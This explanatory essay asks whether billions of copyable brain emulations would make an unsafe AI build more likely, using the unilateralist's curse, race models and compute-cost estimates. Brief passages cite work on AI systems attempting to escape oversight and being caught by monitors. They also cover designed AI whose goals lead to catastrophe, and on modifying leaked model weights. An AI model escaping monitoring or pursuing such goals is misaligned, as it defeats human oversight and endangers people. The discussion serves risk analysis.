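# Would billions of copyable emulated minds make it more likely that someone builds unsafe AI?

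## Emulated minds and the question of who builds AI next

A brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. Nobody has made one, but people who write about the future of technology have discussed the idea for decades because anyone with the file and a spare computer could copy such a mind. A society with emulations could come to have billions of them, including some capable engineers. One worry is that someone in that society would eventually build a dangerous AI, even if nearly everyone else refused to.

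*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the thing it models by any means, while an emulation gives them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if a user asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The distinction matters for any argument about what emulations would decide, because few diaries cover the decision whether to build dangerous AI, and a model trained on one would probably make up the diarist's choice.

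To make an emulation, scientists would first have to learn how small parts of the brain, such as cells and the synapses that join them, respond to their inputs. They would then take one brain apart, record its parts and connections, and rebuild it as a program. In *If Uploads Come First* ("upload" is an older word for an emulation), the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared this to porting software to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the software works. So emulations could arrive before anyone knew how to design a mind from scratch.

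### What follows from being software

A copied mind is identical to the original at first, but the two diverge as their experiences differ. Because a copy needs no childhood or schooling, Hanson expected the population to grow as fast as factories could make hardware, provided somebody paid for it. All the emulations descended from one original person form a copy clan, which Hanson called a copy family. He thought that if scanning a brain was expensive and copying the scan was cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen people might fill almost every job.

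A saved state is a stored snapshot of an emulation, from which a user can start identical copies at any time. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, described how an employer might use saved states. The employer would save a worker's state regularly, find the moment when she was sharpest, and start a copy from that moment for each short job. When the job ended, the employer would delete the copy and give its computer to the next one. For a longer job, the employer would take a new snapshot after she had read the background material and start copies from that. Shulman guessed that this could increase output severalfold on tasks of under an hour or so, but it would mean deleting enormous numbers of short-lived minds. Saved states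 would also let experimenters teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep those that do best, and delete the rest.

Emulations could also run faster than people. At a thousandfold speed-up, an emulation would experience one calendar year as a thousand subjective years. Anna Salamon applied this to an arms race in the talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented joint work with Shulman. The United States built an atomic bomb about four years before the next country did. A leader with the same head start and emulations running at that speed would have four thousand subjective years to work on safety.

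### Designed AI and why it might be unsafe

Designed AI, which some writers call de novo AI, is engineered or trained rather than copied from a brain. All of today's chatbots are designed AI. Salamon bases her case for the danger on a difference in starting values: an emulation starts out with a person's values, good or bad, while a designed AI starts out with whatever aims its makers managed to give it. She argues that a system with goals changes the world to suit them, that more capable systems make deeper changes, and that most changes on a very large scale would kill us. The range of possible values is far wider than the range among animals, and only a small part of it would lead a powerful system to leave human life as it is. She compares hitting that part to threading a needle. Building a designed AI is unsafe if its makers cannot control it and it could do catastrophic harm.

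Her argument depends on how many sets of values are possible, and she offered no experiment to show which of them real training would produce. Not everyone accepts that emulations would be safer than other AI, either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed the comparison in his book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of one chapter, records his doubts that people are often not very nice and that nobody knows how an emulation would behave after being modified. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong written with help from the AI model Claude, raises the sharper objection that developers can see much more of what happens inside a language model than anyone can see inside a person, and will have put far more effort into testing the model.

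### How the question arose

In his essay, Hanson wrote mostly about wages and little about designed AI. He supposed that emulations would come first, because designing intelligence is one of the hardest tasks people face, and then asked what would happen to the labour market. If even a few contract lawyers are willing to be copied as long as each copy can support itself, copying continues until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any one of them will accept. By then, a large share of all contract lawyers are copies of the person who accepts that wage. Near the end, Hanson wrote that human-level AI might eventually arrive at a competitive price, that the era of uploads would then be over, and that he found it particularly hard to see past that point. He also observed that a ban on copying might fail even under a world government, because people could use cryptography to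 hide their copying.

Shulman predicted that competition among copy clans would favour superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He also thought there would be great pressure to run risky experiments on emulation software if a small gain in productivity let one group expand enormously and falling behind left another unable to pay for its hardware. He was referring to experiments that altered emulations, but the same pressure would give a group reason to try designed AI if designed AI were more profitable.

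Salamon and Shulman then focused on designed AI, arguing from few premises that a world of emulations is not a stable state. If human researchers can design a general AI, emulations with the same abilities can too. They would also do it faster, because they could be copied, run at higher speeds and restarted from a saved state. Research would therefore continue until it produced designed AI, unless something stopped it permanently. Salamon added that a single clan might take over, economically or by hacking, and use its new power to invent a powerful AI.

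The first premise is hard to deny if the emulations are faithful. The claim of "faster" progress is less certain. Hanson and Salamon both noticed that computers seem slow to an accelerated mind. If progress in AI depends on long experiments on large machines, a researcher who thinks a thousand times faster mostly waits for what feels like a thousand times longer. That would delay the outcome but not change it. The talk mentions the other possible outcome, a lasting halt to research, only in a phrase and doesn't estimate its probability.

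Salamon thought that emulations probably improve humanity's chances, because people know roughly what human minds are like and can prepare for them, and because emulations that sped up along with their computers could keep track of the AI programs they were testing. Her case also included the four thousand years of lead time. But a careful group has that lead only while its rivals lack emulations, since careless builders get the same four thousand years once emulations are common.

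If emulations come first, designed AI will arrive in a world they already populate. The worry about billions of potential builders applies to this later step, which Bostrom calls the second transition. According to *Superintelligence 27*, he thought emulation probably lowers the risk of the first transition but that the total risk is unclear once a second one follows, even though he expected the second to be less explosive.

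### Where things stand in December 2026

Hanson assumed that emulated minds would come first, but designed AI is far ahead. Companies sell systems that do skilled work, while nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's.

The largest complete wiring map of a nervous system is of a male fruit fly. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) reports that the map covers over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and describes modelling the human brain as still out of reach. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). A human brain has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many. As of 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses was about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of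 the whole, and human checkers had fully corrected the tracing of 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells (Zanichelli and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers need recordings of neural activity as well as wiring maps, because wiring alone does not determine how a brain behaves. These recordings are further behind. Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once. The most complete recordings covered about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in a tiny worm, for minutes or hours at a time. They estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

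Computing power is closer to sufficient. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Max Schons, who co-wrote the report, describes how a team at Fudan University in 2024 simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed and simulated about five minutes of brain activity. It had as many neurons as a human brain, but its wiring was largely guessed from an MRI scan, so it did not reproduce any particular person's mind.

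Two announcements in 2026 sounded like greater progress. In March, the startup Eon Systems presented a fruit-fly brain of over 125,000 neurons connected to a virtual body. The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* that it produced several behaviours, and the company's chief executive seemed to confirm online that it had uploaded a fly. In response, Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, called for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon Systems called the fly "very much a work-in-progress" in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). In November, Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter reports in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over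 five years. Such scans cannot pick out single neurons, so the result would be a simulation by the definitions above.

Most existing models also hold the strength of every connection fixed, according to the LessWrong memo. A human emulation built that way might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not learn or form memories, so it could not do the research needed to build unsafe AI.

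Schons expects the first human brain to run on a computer within the next few decades, not the next few years. The Allen Institute, in *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, also puts it a few decades off, but one of the Allen Institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report, so the two forecasts are hardly independent. Costs are falling quickly. A 2023 estimate for mapping a mouse brain put human proofreading alone at $7 billion to $21 billion, and Schons now sees a way to produce the whole map for about $100 million.

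### How emulations could still come to matter

If designed AI stays ahead of emulation, a second transition in Bostrom's sense may never happen. But we could still reach a world with many emulations where what they might build remains an open question. For example, progress in designed AI could stall for decades, as Hanson assumed it would, though little evidence in 2026 suggests this.

Governments could also agree to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, while brain research continued. The LessWrong memo treats this as the most favourable case for emulations, since they would otherwise compete with much better machines. It puts the chance of a world that both agrees to such a halt and has a real use for emulations in making AI safe at only about 1%, which it calls a rough estimate. Some emulations in that world would have the skills to break the ban.

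Or AI could help produce emulations. Salamon raised the possibility that a partly controlled AI might develop emulation, which might then lead to more sophisticated AI. The LessWrong memo estimates that a human emulation would take at least six months, and probably over a year, after AI reaches general human-level ability, because someone would still have to grow neurons in dishes, test the method on mice and slice up a brain. Dangerous designed AI might already exist by then, and the remaining question would be whether emulations made someone more likely to build another unsafe AI.

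None of these routes leads quickly to billions of emulations. The same memo estimates that one early emulation running at roughly human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 top-end GPUs. At 20,000 each, all the AI chips the memo projects for the end of 2027 could run 5,000 emulations. Running a billion would take 200,000 times as much hardware, or emulations that each need 1/200,000 of the computing power. Billions of emulations would therefore come later, after computing costs have fallen for a long time or someone has found a way to compress emulations, which nobody has yet demonstrated.

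Suppose that period comes, and many of the billions can experiment with designed AI cheaply and in private. Even if nearly all of them think an unsafe build would be a terrible mistake, one could still go ahead. When any one of many well-meaning agents can act alone, a harmful act becomes more likely as their number grows, which philosophers call the unilateralist's curse. But emulations differ from ordinary agents in ways that might reduce this risk. A million copies of one cautious engineer might all refuse for the same reason, members of a clan might restrain each other out of loyalty, and software minds might be easier to watch than people are. Do these differences offset their greater number, or would billions of emulated minds make it more likely that someone builds unsafe AI?

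## Why more potential builders raise the chance of an unsafe build

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) introduced the idea of the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

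Even if every member of a group has good judgement, one of them may still go ahead with a bad plan. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a blog post, gives the example of ten organisations that each judge a difficult plan correctly 90% of the time. If the plan is bad, the chance that all ten recognise this is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

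### The model

Suppose N agents are each deciding whether to build a designed AI. The true value of building it, counting the effects on everyone, is V*, which is negative if the AI would do more harm than good. Each agent's estimate of V* equals V* plus a random error that is independent of the other agents' errors, and the agent builds the AI if its estimate is above zero.

If V* is negative, an agent builds by mistake only when the error is larger than −V*. Bostrom and colleagues write F(x) for the probability that an error is no larger than x. The chance that any given agent makes the mistake is therefore

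p = 1 − F(−V*)

Each agent refrains with probability 1 − p. Because the errors are independent, all N agents refrain with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that at least one of them builds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Bostrom and colleagues assume that errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. A V* of −1 then means that building is bad by about the size of a typical error. At that value, a single agent has a 16% chance of building by mistake. The chance that at least one agent does so is about 50% with four agents, and the same formula gives 82% with ten and 97% with twenty.

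Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. If bidders estimate the value of an oil field independently, the highest bid usually comes from whoever overestimated it most, so the winner tends to pay too much. More bidders make a large overestimate more likely. In the unilateralist's curse, by contrast, the agents care about the common good, and the most optimistic one decides for everybody.

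The risk in the model comes from letting the highest estimate decide. It arises even though no agent is selfish, malicious or biased towards building, and their errors are as likely to be too low as too high. Bostrom and colleagues contrast this with Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. When errors are independent, the average estimate of a group gets closer to the truth as the group grows, while the highest estimate gets further from it. A billion emulations might therefore vote wisely on whether to build dangerous AI and still include one who builds it.

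The model assumes that agents act on their own impressions. An agent could instead reason that if nobody else has gone ahead, the others must have seen something discouraging. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, shows that if everyone reasons this way, the chance of a mistake need not approach 100% as the group grows. Most people don't seem to reason this way. In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors and AI researchers. Participants usually acted alone too often. Fear of being solely responsible for a bad outcome held some of them back, and it reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. A world with billions of potential builders would not meet the first condition.

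### From five agents to billions

An earlier version of the paper, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas's *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), includes a short proof that P approaches 1 as N grows. The only exception is when errors have an upper limit and V* is so negative that no error could make building look good. Otherwise F(−V*) is below 1, so the chance that nobody builds, F(−V*)^N, approaches zero as N grows.

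The proof does not settle the matter, even for a billion minds, because it does not show how fast P rises. That depends on how bad the act is compared with the size of the errors people make in judging it. The table gives the value of V* at which the chance of at least one mistaken build is 50%. These figures are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper. The first column of results uses normal errors, as Bostrom and colleagues do. The other two use errors with the same standard deviation but fatter tails, so extreme errors are more common.

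| Agents able to build | Normal errors | Exponential tails (Laplace distribution) | Power-law tails (Student's t, three degrees of freedom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.1 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| 1,000 | −3.2 | −4.7 | −6.7 |
| 1 million | −4.8 | −9.5 | −67 |
| 1 billion | −6.1 | −14.4 | −674 |
| 8 billion | −6.4 | −15.9 | −1,348 |

If errors are normally distributed, going from a thousand agents to a billion less than doubles the threshold. If the harm from an unsafe build were seven times the size of a typical error, a billion honest agents would have only about a 1 in 800 chance of producing one.

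The result is very different with fatter tails. With the exponential tails in the table, about 25,000 of the same billion agents would mistakenly favour the same build. With power-law tails, each thousandfold increase in population makes the threshold about ten times as extreme, which leaves hardly any act so obviously terrible that every agent would avoid it.

Nobody has measured how people's errors about dangerous AI are distributed, and a small survey would be unlikely to catch the extreme cases that matter. The errors may not follow a normal curve. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, points out that there is little data on rare disasters, so people have to rely on theoretical models and can reach very different conclusions. Systematic caution would help only up to a point. Bostrom and colleagues note in the earlier version that even if agents tend to be too pessimistic,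 the chance that someone acts still grows with their number, as long as some errors are large enough.

Research on language models offers a rough analogy. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied how often a model gives dangerous answers when it receives far more queries than its developers tested. They generated large sets of queries asking how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, and estimated each query's chance of getting harmful information. They then used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict how high that chance would be for the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. Fitting a normal curve to all the scores underestimated the worst query 72% of the time. Extending the trend among only the ten highest scores underestimated it 34% of the time. The study tested queries to a chatbot rather than judgements by independent minds, but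 it shows how a curve that fits typical cases can mislead about the worst one.

### What emulation would change

If all of the roughly eight billion living humans could build dangerous AI, adding eight billion emulations would move the threshold for normal errors only from −6.4 to −6.5. On this model, population growth by itself is a weak reason to fear emulations.

But most of those eight billion humans can't build dangerous AI. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people have the skills and equipment, and that V* is −5. With normal errors, the chance that any of them makes the mistake is about 0.3%. If a billion emulations had the same skills and equipment, nearly 300 would make it. The risk rises with the number of minds able to act, which could grow enormously even if the total population stayed the same.

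John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, applied similar reasoning to engineered plagues. He counted only people who could both make and deliver a weapon, so he put the number who could end civilisation with nuclear weapons at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. For biotechnology, he used the roughly 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques over eight years as a stand-in for the number who might be capable.

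In one model, if E people are capable and each has a chance P of acting in any given year, the median time until somebody does is about 0.7/(E × P) years. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses the same equation to show how the number of people able to make a civilisation-ending plague affects how long civilisation lasts. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of acting per year, the median is 3.8 years with 180,000 such people and 251 years with 2,755. The paper assumes both the one-in-a-million figure and that anyone with the relevant publications could make such a plague.

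Copying could also let one emulation staff a whole AI project with copies of itself. A human who wants to build a powerful AI usually has to persuade colleagues, any of whom might refuse or report the plan.

### When faster minds make more decisions

Sotos's formula uses a chance per year, so its result depends on whether we count calendar years or the emulations' subjective years. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than people and took as many risks per subjective year as people take per calendar year, the median of 3.8 years would shrink to about 1.4 days. But that would be right only if each subjective year brought a full year's worth of new chances to decide on an unsafe build.

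Running emulations faster would sometimes raise the chance of an unsafe build. A fast researcher might come up with a new AI design every subjective month, and could misjudge any of these designs. Moods, grudges and boredom would presumably also develop in subjective time. But events in the outside world would not speed up, so an emulation that lived through a thousand subjective years during 2080 would still see only one year of news.

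Running the same mind from the same saved state on the same evidence would mostly repeat the same decision about whether to build an AI. Many of the minds in an emulation economy might never face that decision. Hanson predicts in *The Age of Em*, his book on such an economy, that most emulations will be temporary copies, deleted after a short task. A copy that exists for an hour to check a contract is unlikely to reconsider whether to build an AI.

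The harder case is a long-lived emulation that keeps returning to the same question. Research on guessing gives some idea of how much its answers would vary. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, studied people's repeated guesses of the number of objects in a container. According to *Averaging the wisdom of crowds* (2017), a University of Amsterdam summary of the study, the average of many guesses by one person was hardly ever better than the average of two guesses by different people. This suggests that at least half of the variation in errors comes from differences between people that persist from one guess to the next.

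Suppose it is exactly half, and that errors are normal. If V* were −2.3, a person whose lasting error is zero and who reconsiders a thousand times would have a 50% chance of making the mistake at least once. With a thousand different people, the chance that at least one makes the mistake would be 50% if V* were −3.2. So reconsidering adds some risk, but less than adding people does. Guessing the contents of a jar is also much simpler than judging an AI project, where someone's deeper convictions might hardly change.

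More time to think could also help a fast emulation correct its mistakes and decide against building. But an agent who decides against building can change its mind the next day, and may then be unable to undo what it builds. If an emulation reconsiders often and acts as soon as it favors building, whether it builds depends on its most optimistic assessment.

### Misjudgement, competition and malice

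The model so far covers only honest misjudgement. Real builders might also be reckless because they are competing with each other, or might want to cause harm.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so cutting precautions helps a team get ahead. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and otherwise there is a disaster. Enmity between teams, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

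If none of the n teams knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(e × n) when μ is less than e × n, and zero otherwise. If μ and e are both 1, the chance is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Extra teams make each team less likely to win, so a team gives up less by cutting precautions.

More teams don't always raise the chance of disaster. If each team knows its own skill but not the others', only the less skilled teams take risks, and with more teams the winner is less likely to be one of them. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. So if skill counts for much more than cutting corners, having more emulations compete could make the winner safer. But the model assumes the race ends when one team wins. If losing teams could keep building afterwards, one of them could still build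 an unsafe AI, however skilled the first winner was.

Fear can drive competition too. Bostrom and colleagues describe the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce a huge explosion and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he told colleagues because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He later concluded that he had overestimated the threat. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this problem mathematically with two players racing to build advanced AI. If each trusts its own safety work more than its rival's, the one that fears catastrophe most has the greatest incentive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a more hopeful case, in which the leading state pauses because it considers catastrophe worse than losing. That works better with a handful of countries than with billions of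 builders, because the leader's pause doesn't stop the others.

Stronger evidence that an AI is dangerous should deter an honest builder, but it might attract a malicious one, so the thresholds in the table offer no protection against malice, however thin the tails. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". The risk from malice depends on whether any such person is able to build. As Sotos notes, if even one capable person is certain to act, everyone else's restraint makes no difference.

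Emulation could raise or lower the number of malicious builders. If companies scan only a few carefully chosen people, none of them may be malicious. But if companies fail to screen out a malicious person, they might make millions of copies of that person.

### Four factors

All these considerations fit into one expression, for any given period:

expected unsafe builds = separate deciders × share able to build × chance that each chooses to × share not stopped

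A separate decider is a mind or group that judges independently of the others whether to build. The third factor covers all three motives and applies to those able to build.

Suppose there are a billion separate decision-makers, and 1% of them are able to build an unsafe AI. If each of those 10 million has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in the next decade, about ten will try. If somebody stops 90% of the attempts, the expected number of unsafe builds is one. The chance of at least one is about 63%, because an average of one can include decades with none and decades with several.

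The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. If a hundred times as many decision-makers could build unsafe AI, restraint would have to cut the chance that each chooses to build it, or surveillance the share who get away with it, by a factor of a hundred to keep the expected number of unsafe builds the same.

There may also be far fewer deciders than minds. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of *The Age of Em*, Hanson imagines clans of billions or even trillions of copies, all descended from about 1,000 people. If copies of the same person always decided alike, the billion deciders in the example would become a thousand, and the expected number of unsafe builds would fall to one in a million. The more strongly copies' errors are correlated, the closer the true figure would be to this lower one.

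The factors can affect one another. Someone determined to build may work harder to avoid detection, so a larger share of attempts could go unstopped than a test on ordinary users would suggest. Society's defences may also be weak, because dangerous AI is a new technology and could cause a kind of disaster that almost never happens. Armstrong observes that treaties and regulators often prevent one actor from imposing a risky project on everyone else, but he expects them to work least well for new technologies and such rare disasters.

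However, a failed attempt can make later ones harder. Partly for this reason, *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how developers can argue that an AI system is safe, rejects the simple formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for the risk from many AI systems acting separately. If developers catch one system trying to escape, they will watch similar systems more closely. The risk is then roughly the chance of a serious attempt multiplied by the chance that one succeeds before anyone catches one. The same would apply to emulations only if someone notices the failures, and an emulation experimenting in private could fail many times without alerting anyone.

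## How many emulations could build AI cheaply and in private

To build a dangerous AI, an emulation would need computing power, the knowledge to use it, enough time, and some way to keep others from interfering. Very few people today could manage this alone. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, cost about $490 million and used 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100 AI chips and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. A billion emulations could include a hundred potential builders or hundreds of millions, depending on how much being software would help them get what they need.

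### What training costs

*Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI programmes, puts the cost of training a frontier model in 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion for late 2027. The final training run is only part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released and the rest to experiments, generating training data and other research. A latecomer who already knows what works can avoid much of this spending.

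Training the best models is getting more expensive, but matching any given model is getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training costs at the frontier grow 3.5-fold a year, but a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Better software also reduces the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of a tenfold reduction each year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a larger reduction, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, based on the models from 2023 to 2025 that used the least computing for their ability.

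Suppose a lone emulation has $1,000 to spend. If chips keep improving at the current rate and software improves tenfold a year, $1,000 would pay for a model as good as Grok 4 about five years after the original. If software improves only threefold a year, it would take about nine years. With better chips and no better software, it would take 33 years.

A lone builder might be closer to the 33 years than the five, because some software progress helps only large projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 arithmetic operations for training, and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a factor of over 20,000, but this is a long extrapolation, because the experiments stopped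 at about 10^18. If the pattern holds, builders with small budgets gain little from better software, and most of their gains come from better chips.

Larger budgets may matter less in the long run. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) compares a developer on a fixed budget, such as $1,000, with a leader whose budget grows exponentially. The leader pulls ahead at first. But each increase in computing improves a model less than the last, while better chips and software help both developers, so the small developer's model eventually comes close to the leader's. This is a theoretical result about how well models predict text, and a small gap in prediction could still mean a large gap in what the models can do.

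Small developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and used 3% as much computing. But somebody has to train the larger model first. If every large developer stopped before building dangerous AI, a lone emulation would have no dangerous model to imitate and would have to make the discoveries itself.

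If a dangerous model already existed, an emulation might not need to train one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. A model's weights are the numbers that define what it has learned, and those of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett therefore counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to cause a catastrophe, even if the original is harmless.

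Open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, are not far behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months in October 2026. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. So the first dangerous AI would probably come from a rich organisation, but many poorer builders could follow if its weights leaked.

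### What a typical emulation could afford

If Hanson is right that copying would drive wages down, most emulations would probably have almost nothing to spend on AI. He argues that employers would keep making copies until wages barely covered the hardware and electricity each copy needs. If emulations then became more productive, employers would make more of them, and wages would fall to the same level again.

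But just running an emulation might take a lot of computing. If an early emulation needs 20,000 GPUs, in line with the LessWrong memo's estimate, and those GPUs are H100s, the same hardware could train Grok 4 in about 17 months.

So it matters how the population reaches a billion, which the memo's figures suggest would take a 200,000-fold improvement. If hardware becomes 200,000 times as plentiful, each emulation still runs on a computer that could train Grok 4 in 17 months. If somebody instead compresses emulations to 1/200,000 of their original size, each runs on a tenth of a GPU, which would take 280,000 years to train Grok 4.

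The table shows how long the same training run would take if each emulation could spare 1% of the computing power it runs on. The times are rough calculations from the two estimates above, and they ignore the difficulty of splitting a training run across many machines.

| Who trains the model | Hardware is 200,000 times as plentiful | Emulations are 1/200,000 of the size |
|---|---|---|
| One emulation | 140 years | 28 million years |
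| One emulation, after software cuts the computing needed 1,000-fold | 51 days | 28,000 years |
| A million emulations together | About an hour | 28 years |
| A million emulations together, after the same 1,000-fold cut | A few seconds | 10 days |

If hardware is plentiful, emulations' poverty would protect us from unsafe AI only until software improved. If emulations are compressed, poverty would keep nearly all individuals from building anything like Grok 4 for a very long time, but it wouldn't stop large groups. Grok 4 is only a yardstick here, because nobody knows how much computing a dangerous AI would take.

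Hanson's argument is also about wages, so it does not apply to anyone who lives off property. Companies that rent out hardware, and their shareholders, could have a large surplus. A copy clan could save as a group, but its members would have to agree on what to buy, so a million emulations might count as only one decision-maker.

An emulation that owned its computer could save itself, switch off, and leave the computer to train an AI for 17 months. Humans can't suspend their living expenses like this because they have to keep eating. At subsistence wages, though, most emulations would presumably rent their computers and lose them when they stopped paying.

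Spare computing might be most common at the start, before copies had filled the available machines. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible histories of the technology to see how many emulations a million dollars could run when the first one arrived. In 56% of the simulations, hardware was the last part of the technology to be ready, and a million dollars could then run one emulation at most. When brain scanning or neuroscience came last, the most typical results were below a thousand emulations, but the top quarter reached several billion or more, and the top tenth at least 10^16. With a different record of past computing power, hardware came last in only 32% of the simulations.

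Sandberg's inputs are largely his own guesses, so the percentages mean little by themselves, but they do show that if people learn to emulate brains late, after decades of cheaper chips, there could be a sudden glut of computing power for emulations to use. *Superintelligence 27* adds that abundant hardware gives small projects a better chance of building AI, and that small projects are less likely to be careful about safety.

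### Knowledge and staff

Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier of AI, so a government that recruited many of them into a secret programme might find it hard to avoid notice. A project staffed by copies of one such researcher would not have this problem.

Staff are also a large expense today. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimate that staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs for the frontier models they studied, and hardware for 47% to 67%. Copies would need hardware of their own, but at subsistence wages they would cost far less than human AI researchers, who can demand high pay because there are so few of them. Saved states would also reduce the need to train staff, since the project could teach one copy to prepare data and another to program chips, then duplicate each as needed.

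Thinking alone might not be enough, however. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past algorithmic advances. The team found that the largest advances had taken a lot of computing to develop and validate, because their benefits did not show up properly in small tests. A thousand brilliant copies with one small computer might therefore be unable to tell which of their many ideas work.

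Even a correct idea might be of little use to poor emulations. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI's abilities only if the developer has enough computing power to exploit them. It also suggests that researchers with a fixed amount of computing power might instead find algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Poor emulations would have a strong reason to do this research. If they published successful results, they would lower the cost of building AI for all the other emulations.

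### Faster thought and slower computers

Running an emulation faster would save time but not money. Sandberg assumes that an emulation needs computing power in proportion to its speed, so a subjective year costs the same whether it takes a year or an afternoon. Sped up a thousandfold, an emulated lawyer could spend ten subjective years learning to build AI and finish in less than four days. But somebody would have to pay for ten years of running costs, which an emulation on subsistence wages could not afford.

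Shulman (2012) suggested in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that if computing power were abundant, emulations could run faster than people and create even more capable successors. But the computers training the AI would not speed up with them. If a human project spends half its time thinking and half waiting for computers, making the thinking a thousand times faster only about halves the total time.

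At that speed, a training run of 100 days would last 274 subjective years. An emulation could avoid the wait by saving itself and restarting when the run finished, but someone might still discover the run during those 100 days. Planning would leave much less time for discovery, since two subjective years of it would take under 18 hours.

In an exchange on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one participant accepted that designed AI might follow emulations within a year or two of calendar time, but pointed out that the emulations could live through thousands of subjective years before then. Humans would still have very little time to prepare.

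Salamon used "Moore's Law of Mad Science", a joke by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, to give a reason why emulations might cope better than humans as computers improve. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In Yudkowsky's version, the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. The serious point is that when computers are powerful enough, people can build dangerous things by brute force without understanding them well.

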